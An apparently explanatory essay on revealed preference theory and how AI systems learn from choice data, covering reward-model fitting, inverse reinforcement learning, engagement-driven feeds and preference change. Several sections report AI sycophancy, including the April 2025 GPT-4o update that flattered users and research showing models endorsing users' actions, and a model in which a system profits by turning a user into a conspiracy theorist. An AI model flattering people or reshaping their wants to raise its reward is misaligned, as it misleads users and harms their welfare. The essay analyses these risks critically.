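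The rule is also stricter than GARP. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, it requires A to beat C in 88%. A group's combined choices may violate this even when each member is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The fitted scores are all equal, as they would be if every rater were indifferent between the answers.

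Rawat reports a worse failure, which Ge and colleagues proved possible in 2024. Developers often have to assume that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under that assumption, the Bradley-Terry fit can violate even the Pareto criterion, ranking one answer above another that every rater prefers. In a simulation of the proof's example, this happened more often as the number of comparisons grew, and the rate eventually reached 100%. Ge and colleagues also describe a voting rule that avoids the problem.

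Some developers now have an AI model compare the answers, sometimes using a written list of principles. This costs less, but the scores no longer come from people's choices, and it is even less clear whose preferences they represent.

### Inferring a goal from a sequence of actions

People's actions often have consequences that come later, so a single choice may say little about their goals. A driver who turns left may dislike the road on the right or want to reach something further along the road on the left. Economists have studied such sequences since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning separately, from about 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In both, the probability that a person takes action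 *a* in situation *s* is

P(*a* in *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*))

where the sum covers every action *b* open to her. *Q* is the immediate reward from an action plus the value of the situations it leads to, with less weight on later ones. When there are only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry rule with *Q* in place of the score.

The method can work at a very large scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The fitted function improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

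Both techniques keep some assumptions of revealed preference theory and relax others.

| | Revealed preference theory | Learning from human feedback | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | no contradictions allowed | one set of scores plus random error | one goal, usually plus random error |
| Whose choices | one person's | many raters', pooled | one person's, or many people's pooled |
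| Who lives with the result | the chooser | usually somebody else | usually the chooser |
| What the chooser must know | what is on offer | which answer is better | where each action leads |
| What the data give at best | a ranking | differences between scores | a reward function, under further assumptions |

Random error in a model of choice can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose Omar drives to work through the park on 73% of mornings and takes the highway on the rest. Economists usually assume that he has reasons nobody recorded. Perhaps on the highway mornings he had heard on the radio that the park road was icy, so he took the best route every day. In one early version of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2007, the highway mornings are mistakes. In other versions, he likes variety. Rawat and Rust point out that the economists' model and the taste for variety lead to the same formula.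 But a navigation app that always sends Omar through the park would correct him if the highway mornings were mistakes, and would send him onto an icy road if he took the highway to avoid ice.

### Scenery or pastries

Even if we knew what the error meant, Omar's commute would not reveal his goal. With the random error on a scale of 1, his taking the park route on 73% of mornings implies that it is worth 1.0 more to him than the highway. The park route also ends at a bakery, so he may choose it for the scenery alone or for the pastries alone. Both explanations fit his driving equally well, but they lead to opposite predictions if the bakery moves to the end of the highway. He will still take the park route on 73% of mornings if he drives for the scenery, but on only 27% if he drives for the pastries.

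Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how general this problem is. Let *π*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that Omar takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) the probability that this leads to situation *s*′. Let *λ* be the amount of randomness in his choices and *γ* the weight he gives to the next period. Now assign any value *v* to each situation. The reward function

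*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* ln *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

fits his behaviour exactly, whatever values one picked. A count shows why. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so they supply only 20 independent numbers, and ten rewards remain free.

If every *v* is zero, the formula gives each of Omar's actions a reward based on how often he takes it. Rawat and Rust discuss this solution as a warning, because it fits all his behaviour without explaining any of it. It amounts to a numerical version of the behaviourist definition of preference, and it may fail to predict his choices once the bakery moves.

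Watching him after the move can solve the problem. Let *c* be the value he gives to the scenery and *b* the value he gives to the bakery. Before the move, his choices show that *c* + *b* = 1. If he then takes each route half the time, they show that *c* − *b* = 0, so each is worth 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices in two environments is enough in general if the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead. Observing two people with the same goal but different patience can also be enough. The reward is then known except for a constant added everywhere.

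Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test. For *n* situations, a researcher builds a matrix from the two sets of transition probabilities and the two discount rates, and checks whether its rank is 2*n* − 1. They also found that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward in one common case, where it may depend on something that people's actions never influence, such as the weather. Omar may be far happier on sunny days, but he can't choose the sunshine, so his driving doesn't reveal how much he values it. Someone measuring his welfare would need to know this, even though a navigation app may not.

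### Knowing what the driver believes

Researchers who know where actions lead, but not what the person choosing believes, have to assume that the person knows where they lead too. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. If Omar hasn't heard that the bakery has moved, he will keep driving through the park to its old address, and an algorithm that makes this assumption will wrongly infer that he does it for the scenery. Rawat and Rust call the assumption strong and possibly dubious, and note that even methods that need no explicit model of where actions lead rely on it.

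When researchers can assume what someone wants, they can sometimes use that person's choices to infer beliefs instead of preferences. For example, it is reasonable to assume that a professional tennis player wants to win the game. Anderson and colleagues used this assumption and players' serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances, and concluded that some of those beliefs were distorted.

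Another solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. In a study of people who read novels in paid instalments, researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, and measured all other rewards against that. Rawat and Rust stress that such an assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the model may still fit every observed choice but fail to predict what readers will do when the publisher changes its prices.

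These methods can succeed in practice. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers fitted a model to an untreated group and correctly predicted how a treated group would behave. They also cite work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. Accurate predictions are good evidence that a model has captured what drives people's behaviour. But all these methods assume that people are trying, with some error, to get what they want.

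### Three Noras who all take the cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a goal *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's habits and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed behaviour *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

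Suppose Nora takes cake over fruit salad every time. At least three pairs fit.

| | Reward from cake | Reward from fruit salad | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational Nora | 1 | 0 | takes whatever has the higher reward |
| Anti-rational Nora | −1 | 0 | takes whatever has the lower reward |
| Indifferent Nora | 0 | 0 | takes cake, whatever the rewards |

A helpful robot should bring Nora cake if she is rational and fruit salad if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, what it brings makes no difference. Any goal fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that always takes the cake, whatever the goal.

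Observing choices in more environments does not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what Nora would do in every situation. If Omar is rational, his driving after the bakery moved implies that the scenery and the pastries are worth 0.5 each. If he is anti-rational, and takes whichever route to work he will enjoy less, the same choices imply that they are worth −0.5 each.

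When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of Nora has to generate her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The three accounts in the table add only a few lines to that program, which puts them among the simplest possible. We can also reverse the true account, whatever it is, by putting minus signs in front of both the goal and the planner, which adds almost nothing to its length. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora loves cake or hates it.

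Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account of a person is probably more complicated than the three in the table, in which case a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of these people must include the size of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about complexity as a conjecture, because proving it would require an exact definition of a reasonable account of a person, and anyone who had that definition would already have nearly solved the problem.

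A robot that guesses Nora's goal wrongly could serve her very badly. Whatever the robot does, her behaviour is consistent with some goal that the robot would miss by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Nobody believes that Nora is anti-rational, or that the woman who takes cake would be better off with death. One could argue that evolution would have eliminated people who worked against their own goals. In response to a similar argument, Armstrong and Mindermann say that what people want is not the same as what evolution selects for. They think people's general agreement about what others want shows that we share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is sensible. They call these normative assumptions and argue that we could not have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

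Evidence about how somebody reaches a decision can also help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. Her bet is the same either way. But if Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it bets when it expects to win or to lose. Even then, we would have to know that the part of the program labelled "cards" represents the cards, and establishing what the parts of a human brain represent is much harder.

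The theorem does not rule out learning goals from behaviour. We can exclude the anti-rational Nora with a very mild assumption, such as that people usually pick what is better for them when the choice is simple. Ordinary human weaknesses are the more serious difficulty, because reasonable people disagree about them.

### Paying for a gym and staying at home

Skalse and Abate (2025) study one such weakness in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Most work in the field assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, so that a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *t* periods away has a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + *t*).

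Suppose that buying a gym membership lowers Nora's utility by 1 now, exercising lowers it by 16 in the next period, and the benefit of exercise raises it by 30 in the period after that. She divides utility one period away by 2 and utility two periods away by 3. When she decides whether to join, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 she gets from going home. Once she has joined and the time to exercise comes, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumes that she discounts at a constant rate has to find another reason why she would pay for a gym and not use it.

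Skalse and Abate prove that even when we know people discount in this way, unlimited data on their behaviour generally cannot identify the best course of action. Bernheim's three accounts of Omar's savings posed the same problem. An AI system that plans somebody's exercise or savings has to rely on one such account, which its developers must choose because the data cannot determine it.

### Assistants that agree with their users

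Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI system can change the choices it learns from. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements might infer from their purchases that they love the products. Chatbots can also influence their own ratings by telling people what they like to hear.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the combination of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the case doesn't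 show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard automated tests also looked good. The approval data favoured the update, but there was a warning in the verbal reports of some of its expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

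The 73 raters who approved the answer about ibuprofen are invented, but real raters have made the same mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Reward models fitted to people's preferences also sometimes scored such answers above correct ones.

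Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

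These participants may not have been worse off. Some were probably in the right, and the researchers measured people's intentions, not how their relationships turned out. But a developer who fitted a reward model to their ratings would have trained the chatbot to flatter. If Omar asks for advice about a quarrel with his brother, he rates the answer within minutes, long before he can know whether following it will end the relationship.

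## What each position implies for training AI on choice data

Suppose the company behind Omar's assistant also runs a feed of short videos in the same app. On Monday evening Omar opens the feed to find out how to mend his bicycle chain. He watches a video about it and nine more, gives three of them a thumbs-up, approves the assistant's advice about his brother, goes to bed an hour late and comes back on Tuesday. The company has to decide which of the recorded clicks, ratings and visits to train on.

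Researchers seldom say what choice data represent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most use preferences in place of values, which they never define. It traces the usual training methods to revealed preference theory. The economists and philosophers who have debated that theory wrote mainly about shoppers, voters and governments, so we have to infer what they would advise the company, except where a later author has applied their arguments to AI in print.

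### What Omar would choose on Sunday

Gul and Pesendorfer wrote about economics, not AI, but we can infer much of what they would tell the company. If it wants to predict what Omar will watch next, his clicks are the right data, and it doesn't need to know why he clicks. It should not try to correct his aims. If it holds back videos after midnight because it thinks he should be asleep, it is acting as a therapist, which they warned economists not to do.

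They would not have to accept that more clicks mean a better app, though, because Omar also makes choices about the feed when he changes its settings, sets limits or moves to a rival app. The company could ask him on Sunday to choose between a feed that stops after half an hour and one that doesn't. If he takes the first, that precommitment counts as a choice just as his clicks do. A company that trains only on clicks ignores this evidence, and if it sells advertising, it has a reason not to collect such evidence.

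It is less clear that Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare could guide an assistant that acts for Omar, because they built it to judge institutions. An economist who reports that everyone in the canteen would vote to drop the burgers leaves the vote to the customers, but an assistant that cancels Omar's film subscription because it predicts he would cancel has acted before he chose anything. His choice may also depend on the time, if he would cancel on Sunday morning and renew on Monday night. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that hiring an assistant is a choice too, so it may do whatever he has authorised. That reply covers clear instructions, but if he has only said "keep my spending sensible", either the designers need their own view of what is good for him or the assistant has to ask. Asking seems closer to the spirit of Gul and Pesendorfer's position.

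### Ten videos, two explanations

A well-meaning company can still go wrong by training on clicks. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has a deliberate side, which decides whether to open the app and would like to stop at a sensible point, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen.

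Each video is worth *v* on average to Omar's deliberate side while he still wants to watch, and costs him *W*, the value of what he could be doing instead. After each video there is a probability *q* that he wants another. There is also a probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, that the video hooks his impulsive side, which starts the next one without consulting the deliberate side. On average,

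videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos he wants and the second covers those he watches after he has had enough. Let *v* be 2, *W* be 1 and *q* be 0.8, so that he wants five videos.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Omar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
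| 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

As the company makes its videos more moreish, Omar's viewing time climbs steadily until he suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version that keeps users longest gives them no net benefit. But Omar would watch for just as long, ten videos, if they were not moreish at all and held his interest longer, with *q* at 0.9. His net benefit would then be 10.

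A funnier video may be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching after, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that companies should remove everything moreish. They suggest that companies collect other evidence. If users' satisfaction in surveys rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but moreish. Companies can also count how many people open the app, not just how long they stay. They can suggest a break, which should make little difference to people who still want to watch but should help those who are merely hooked to stop. And they can check whether more users switch on such breaks themselves as the feed is tuned for engagement.

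Apart from the surveys, these are all choices, so Gul and Pesendorfer could use them too. But somebody has to interpret them, because a user who leaves at a break may have been hooked or may have been annoyed by the interruption. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences depend on a designer's sense of what a feature does, which the data alone cannot provide.

A critic could call this paternalism, since the company sides with the part of Omar that it finds more respectable. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that Omar's long-run preferences are his actual ones. If so, the company is serving Omar's aim rather than its own, but, as with his savings, his behaviour can't confirm the assumption.

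### Recommending something dull

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) examines which videos an app should recommend. It draws partly on Gul and Pesendorfer's work on temptation and gives each video two values. Enrichment is what the user gets from watching the video, and temptation is its immediate pull. In the model, people choose by a weighted average of the two. They can also leave the app for something else, and the best recommendation depends on that alternative.

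Suppose that Omar's choices give enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation three quarters.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on Omar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| documentary | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| cat videos | 1 | 12 | 9.25 |
| betting site | −4 | 8 | 5 |
| sleep | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Early in the evening, his alternative to the app is the betting site. If the app recommends the documentary, he will leave to bet, so it should recommend the science show. At midnight, his alternative is sleep. The science show would keep him up, so the app should recommend the documentary, because he will turn it down and go to sleep. Offering cat videos alongside the science show makes him worse off at either time, because he will choose the cat videos. An extra option can therefore harm him, as it can in Gul and Pesendorfer's own model.

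The company can't observe enrichment, so Anwar and colleagues estimate it by combining clicks with ratings. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate a video than when they choose one. This is plausible for a film that somebody rates the next day but doubtful for a chatbot, since people also give high ratings to flattery. Their recommender beat its rivals in simulations. One of these used real film ratings, but Anwar and colleagues had to generate the clicks for it.

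Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that any feed has to serve either the self that clicks or the self that reflects, so a feed built on clicks isn't neutral. They also suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of feed at the start. This is a good answer, and Gul and Pesendorfer could accept it. But Anwar and colleagues are too confident that users would always choose the enriching feed. Omar may not think he needs it, since people are partly unaware of their own problems with self-control.

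Users can train a feed by ignoring what they don't want, but Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, proves that this works only if they look far enough ahead. Otherwise the algorithm steers them towards its own objective. Suppose Nora plays music while she works. Songs by her favourite singer keep her listening for 40 minutes on average and calm music for ten, though calm music is better for her work. If the app maximizes listening time, she has to refuse the singer more than three times in four before the app gains more from playing calm music. Each time she refuses, she misses a song she would have enjoyed, and the benefit comes later. A button that takes a little effort and brings no reward makes training the feed much easier, because she can press it to signal her disinterest without having to leave.

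Such behaviour is also a problem for anyone who infers preferences from clicks. When Nora refuses the singer, she is telling the app what to play next. An observer who infers that she dislikes the song will be wrong about that and about her evenings off.

### Feedback given by mistake

By inference, Bernheim's approach would keep Omar's choices as the standard for the app but discard feedback he gave under a frame shown to mislead him. Suppose one of the videos he approved was an advertisement that looked like an independent review. If a short quiz shows that he took it for a review, the company should drop his thumbs-up. It should also drop approvals of the ibuprofen answer by raters who didn't know about the risk.

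Autoplay is harder, because Omar could see what he was watching. If he thought ten minutes had passed when it had been an hour, he was mistaken about a fact, and there is a case for discarding what he watched after that. If he knew the time and carried on, his choice on Monday night conflicts with his plan on Sunday. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would then leave the two evenings unranked.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to this way of repairing preferences. It argues that a list of preferences does not determine which conditions disqualify a choice, so economists have to bring in judgements about human flourishing from outside. This seems right about addiction and midnight viewing. The objection is weaker for the disguised advertisement, because anyone can compare what Omar believed with what was on the screen. That case still requires the value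 judgement that a choice based on a false belief deserves less respect, but few people would reject it.

A company that can't rank two options doesn't always have to recommend one. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, design a recommender for outings that makes no suggestion, or suggests something safer, unless the user is likely to benefit. Suppose a restaurant across town has a 60% chance of being worth 15 to Omar and a 40% chance of being worth 5, and the trip there subtracts 8. He has a 60% chance of being better off for going, so the recommender suggests the restaurant if the required chance is 50% but not if it is 70%. A second rule allows the suggestion only if Omar's expected regret is below a set limit. If a café next door would leave him 4 better off for certain, then in the bad case the restaurant leaves him 7 worse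 off than the café would have, and his expected regret is 40% of 7, or 2.8.

A recommender can easily avoid paternalism by staying silent, since Omar then chooses for himself. But it still has to estimate what the dinner is worth to him. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers, because nobody can observe how a real person's evening would have gone without the recommendation.

### Asking again a month later

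Hausman and McPherson accept choices as evidence of welfare when people are informed, self-interested and good judges of what benefits them. From this we can again infer that the company should trust some entries in Omar's record far more than others. His rating of the bicycle repair video is good evidence, because by Tuesday he knows whether the chain is holding, and he mended it for his own sake. His approval of the advice about his brother is much weaker evidence, since he approved it too early and in anger, and his brother's welfare is also at stake.

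Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a similar distinction for different reasons. They think reward models can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh one aim against another. But raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions have not considered whether it is good for the user's life as a whole, so scores fitted to their comparisons are a poor guide for an assistant that helps somebody over many years.

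An obvious remedy is to collect the rating later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask companies to offer at least one version of their assistant trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The training would reward outcomes that appear days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, with limits on harm to other people. They admit that this is difficult. Reports about someone's life a month later are noisy and much rarer than immediate thumbs-ups, and it is hard to tell which of many conversations affected the outcome.

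Anderson and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by making this version optional. The user chooses whether the assistant should do as it is told, think a problem through with him or challenge him like a coach. The assistant has to give reasons when it disagrees, and the user can overrule it. These rules force nothing on Omar, and Gul and Pesendorfer could count his decision to switch on the coach as one more choice.

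But the designers still decide what to measure, and regret is an imperfect measure. Omar may regret apologising to his brother because he got a cold reply, though he would have been wrong not to try. He may also regret nothing because the assistant has spent the month telling him he was right.

### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Waiting a month doesn't reveal why Omar made these choices. Suppose two of his ten videos were his niece's, and he watches everything she posts to encourage her. He sat through a third, a war report, because he thinks people should know about the war. He approved the assistant's answer partly because it had been polite. Sen's arguments apply to each of these choices, though he wasn't writing about apps. If the company infers that Omar enjoys war reports and sends him twenty more, it will have misread his choice, because he watched the first one out of duty.

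What people choose also depends on the menu of options. Suppose the company removes independent news channels from the feed and Omar responds by skipping the news altogether, like Sen's reader who gives up newspapers after the government bans the dissident one. His choice data will look the same as if he had lost interest in current affairs.

Edelman and colleagues, citing Sen, argue that revealed preference is a limited measure of benefit. In their example, a person who puts career before relationships leaves the same record of choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how one value supports another. If Omar says he cares about honesty because it lets people trust each other, an assistant could apply that reason to a situation he has never faced. If he asks for help with his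 health, the assistant could find out whether he means energy and enjoyment or a longer life.

They don't think asking people to compare more pairs of options would solve the problem. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, and anyone who wants to learn whether Omar values integrity must already know which ones test it. The same difficulty arose with the last apple, where only someone who understood table manners could design the test with the pears.

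Edelman and colleagues deny that their approach imposes one vision of a good life. They compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what to say. This is only partly reassuring, because they want their models to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, and the models may then have no way to represent a person who simply likes silly videos. By their own account, the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

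Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those people expect of a good assistant, instead of making it the general aim to match an individual's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those standards. The standards might then require the assistant to give Omar an honest opinion about the quarrel even if he would rather not hear it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that the people affected set the standards, and that different systems can follow different ones. Gul and Pesendorfer might find this more acceptable than it first appears, because it relies on agreement. But Omar may never have had a say, and reasonable people may not agree on what a good assistant would tell him.

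### A feed that changes what Omar wants

All these proposals use Omar's record to learn about him, but the feed helped produce that record. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that someone who keeps choosing the same kind of content may have wanted it all along, may have acquired the taste through earlier exposure, or both. The effect of exposure doesn't always grow, because other experiences can weaken it. The same uncertainty applies to assistants, since a user's next question may partly reflect the last reply. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) concludes that revealed preferences are not always independent evidence of welfare when a system helps create the wants it satisfies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's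 objectives gradually become the user's own wishes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how ordinary training can reward a system for changing what people want. In its main example, a system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates conspiracy theories at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, over five rounds the system scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 by converting him and 0 by respecting his original wishes. A system that maximizes clicks over time, with each click scored by Bob's preferences at that point, will convert him.

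The company could instead train only on the preferences Bob has at the start. This works well if he starts out hating conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a therapy chatbot is trained on what a patient called Charlie approves of at the outset. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

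Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either encourages influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system often can't do anything. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence may look desirable. If the videos were about opera, which Bob finds tedious at first and later loves, few people would want to prevent that change.

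This is harder for Gul and Pesendorfer than for their critics. They define Bob's welfare by what he would choose, and he would choose differently before and after using the feed. They could rely on his choice between feeds before he has used either, as their temptation model relies on what Nora books at noon. But that works only if he can foresee how the feed will change him. After a year, Bob would choose to keep the conspiracy theories, and overruling him based on his earlier preferences looks much like correcting people's aims, which Gul and Pesendorfer oppose.

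Bernheim and Rangel could treat "before" and "after" as two frames and approve of an influence only if Bob would choose it in both. One of the eight rules that Carroll and colleagues consider similarly rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A system that follows such a rule may seldom do anything. Bernheim can also treat the choices Bob bases on conspiracy theories as suspect, because the theories are false. He has no such reason to discard a love of opera, so his criterion would neither recommend the opera videos nor advise against them.

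Sugden judges by opportunity, so the change in Bob's wants matters less to him as long as Bob can still leave or switch to another feed. But a feed has to put one video first, and Sugden's standard doesn't determine which.

In principle, Hausman's position handles this case best. If welfare isn't the satisfaction of preferences, then changing what Bob prefers doesn't by definition change what is good for him. We can say he is worse off because he has fallen out with his friends and believes false things, even if he clicks happily. In practice, the company would need a measure of how his life is going that the feed can't distort, and the feed may distort even his own reports of satisfaction or regret.

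Sen's idea of ranking one's rankings suggests asking whether Bob wants to have the wants that the feed would give him. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes the related proposal that developers control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that any changes are ones people endorse on reflection, rest on sound information and do not come from manipulation. The paper doesn't aim for zero influence, and points out that schools and public health campaigns already shape what people want on purpose. But the proposal depends on when people reflect, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may sincerely endorse the change. The paper also cites evidence that the way researchers ask about preferences helps to create the answers.

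The company could at least measure its influence by giving some new users, chosen at random, a feed that doesn't adapt to their clicks, much as the Facebook experimenters paid some people to stay off the site. If those users developed the same tastes as everyone else, the company could be more confident in treating Omar's clicks as evidence about Omar. If they didn't, his record partly reflects the company's own effect on him.
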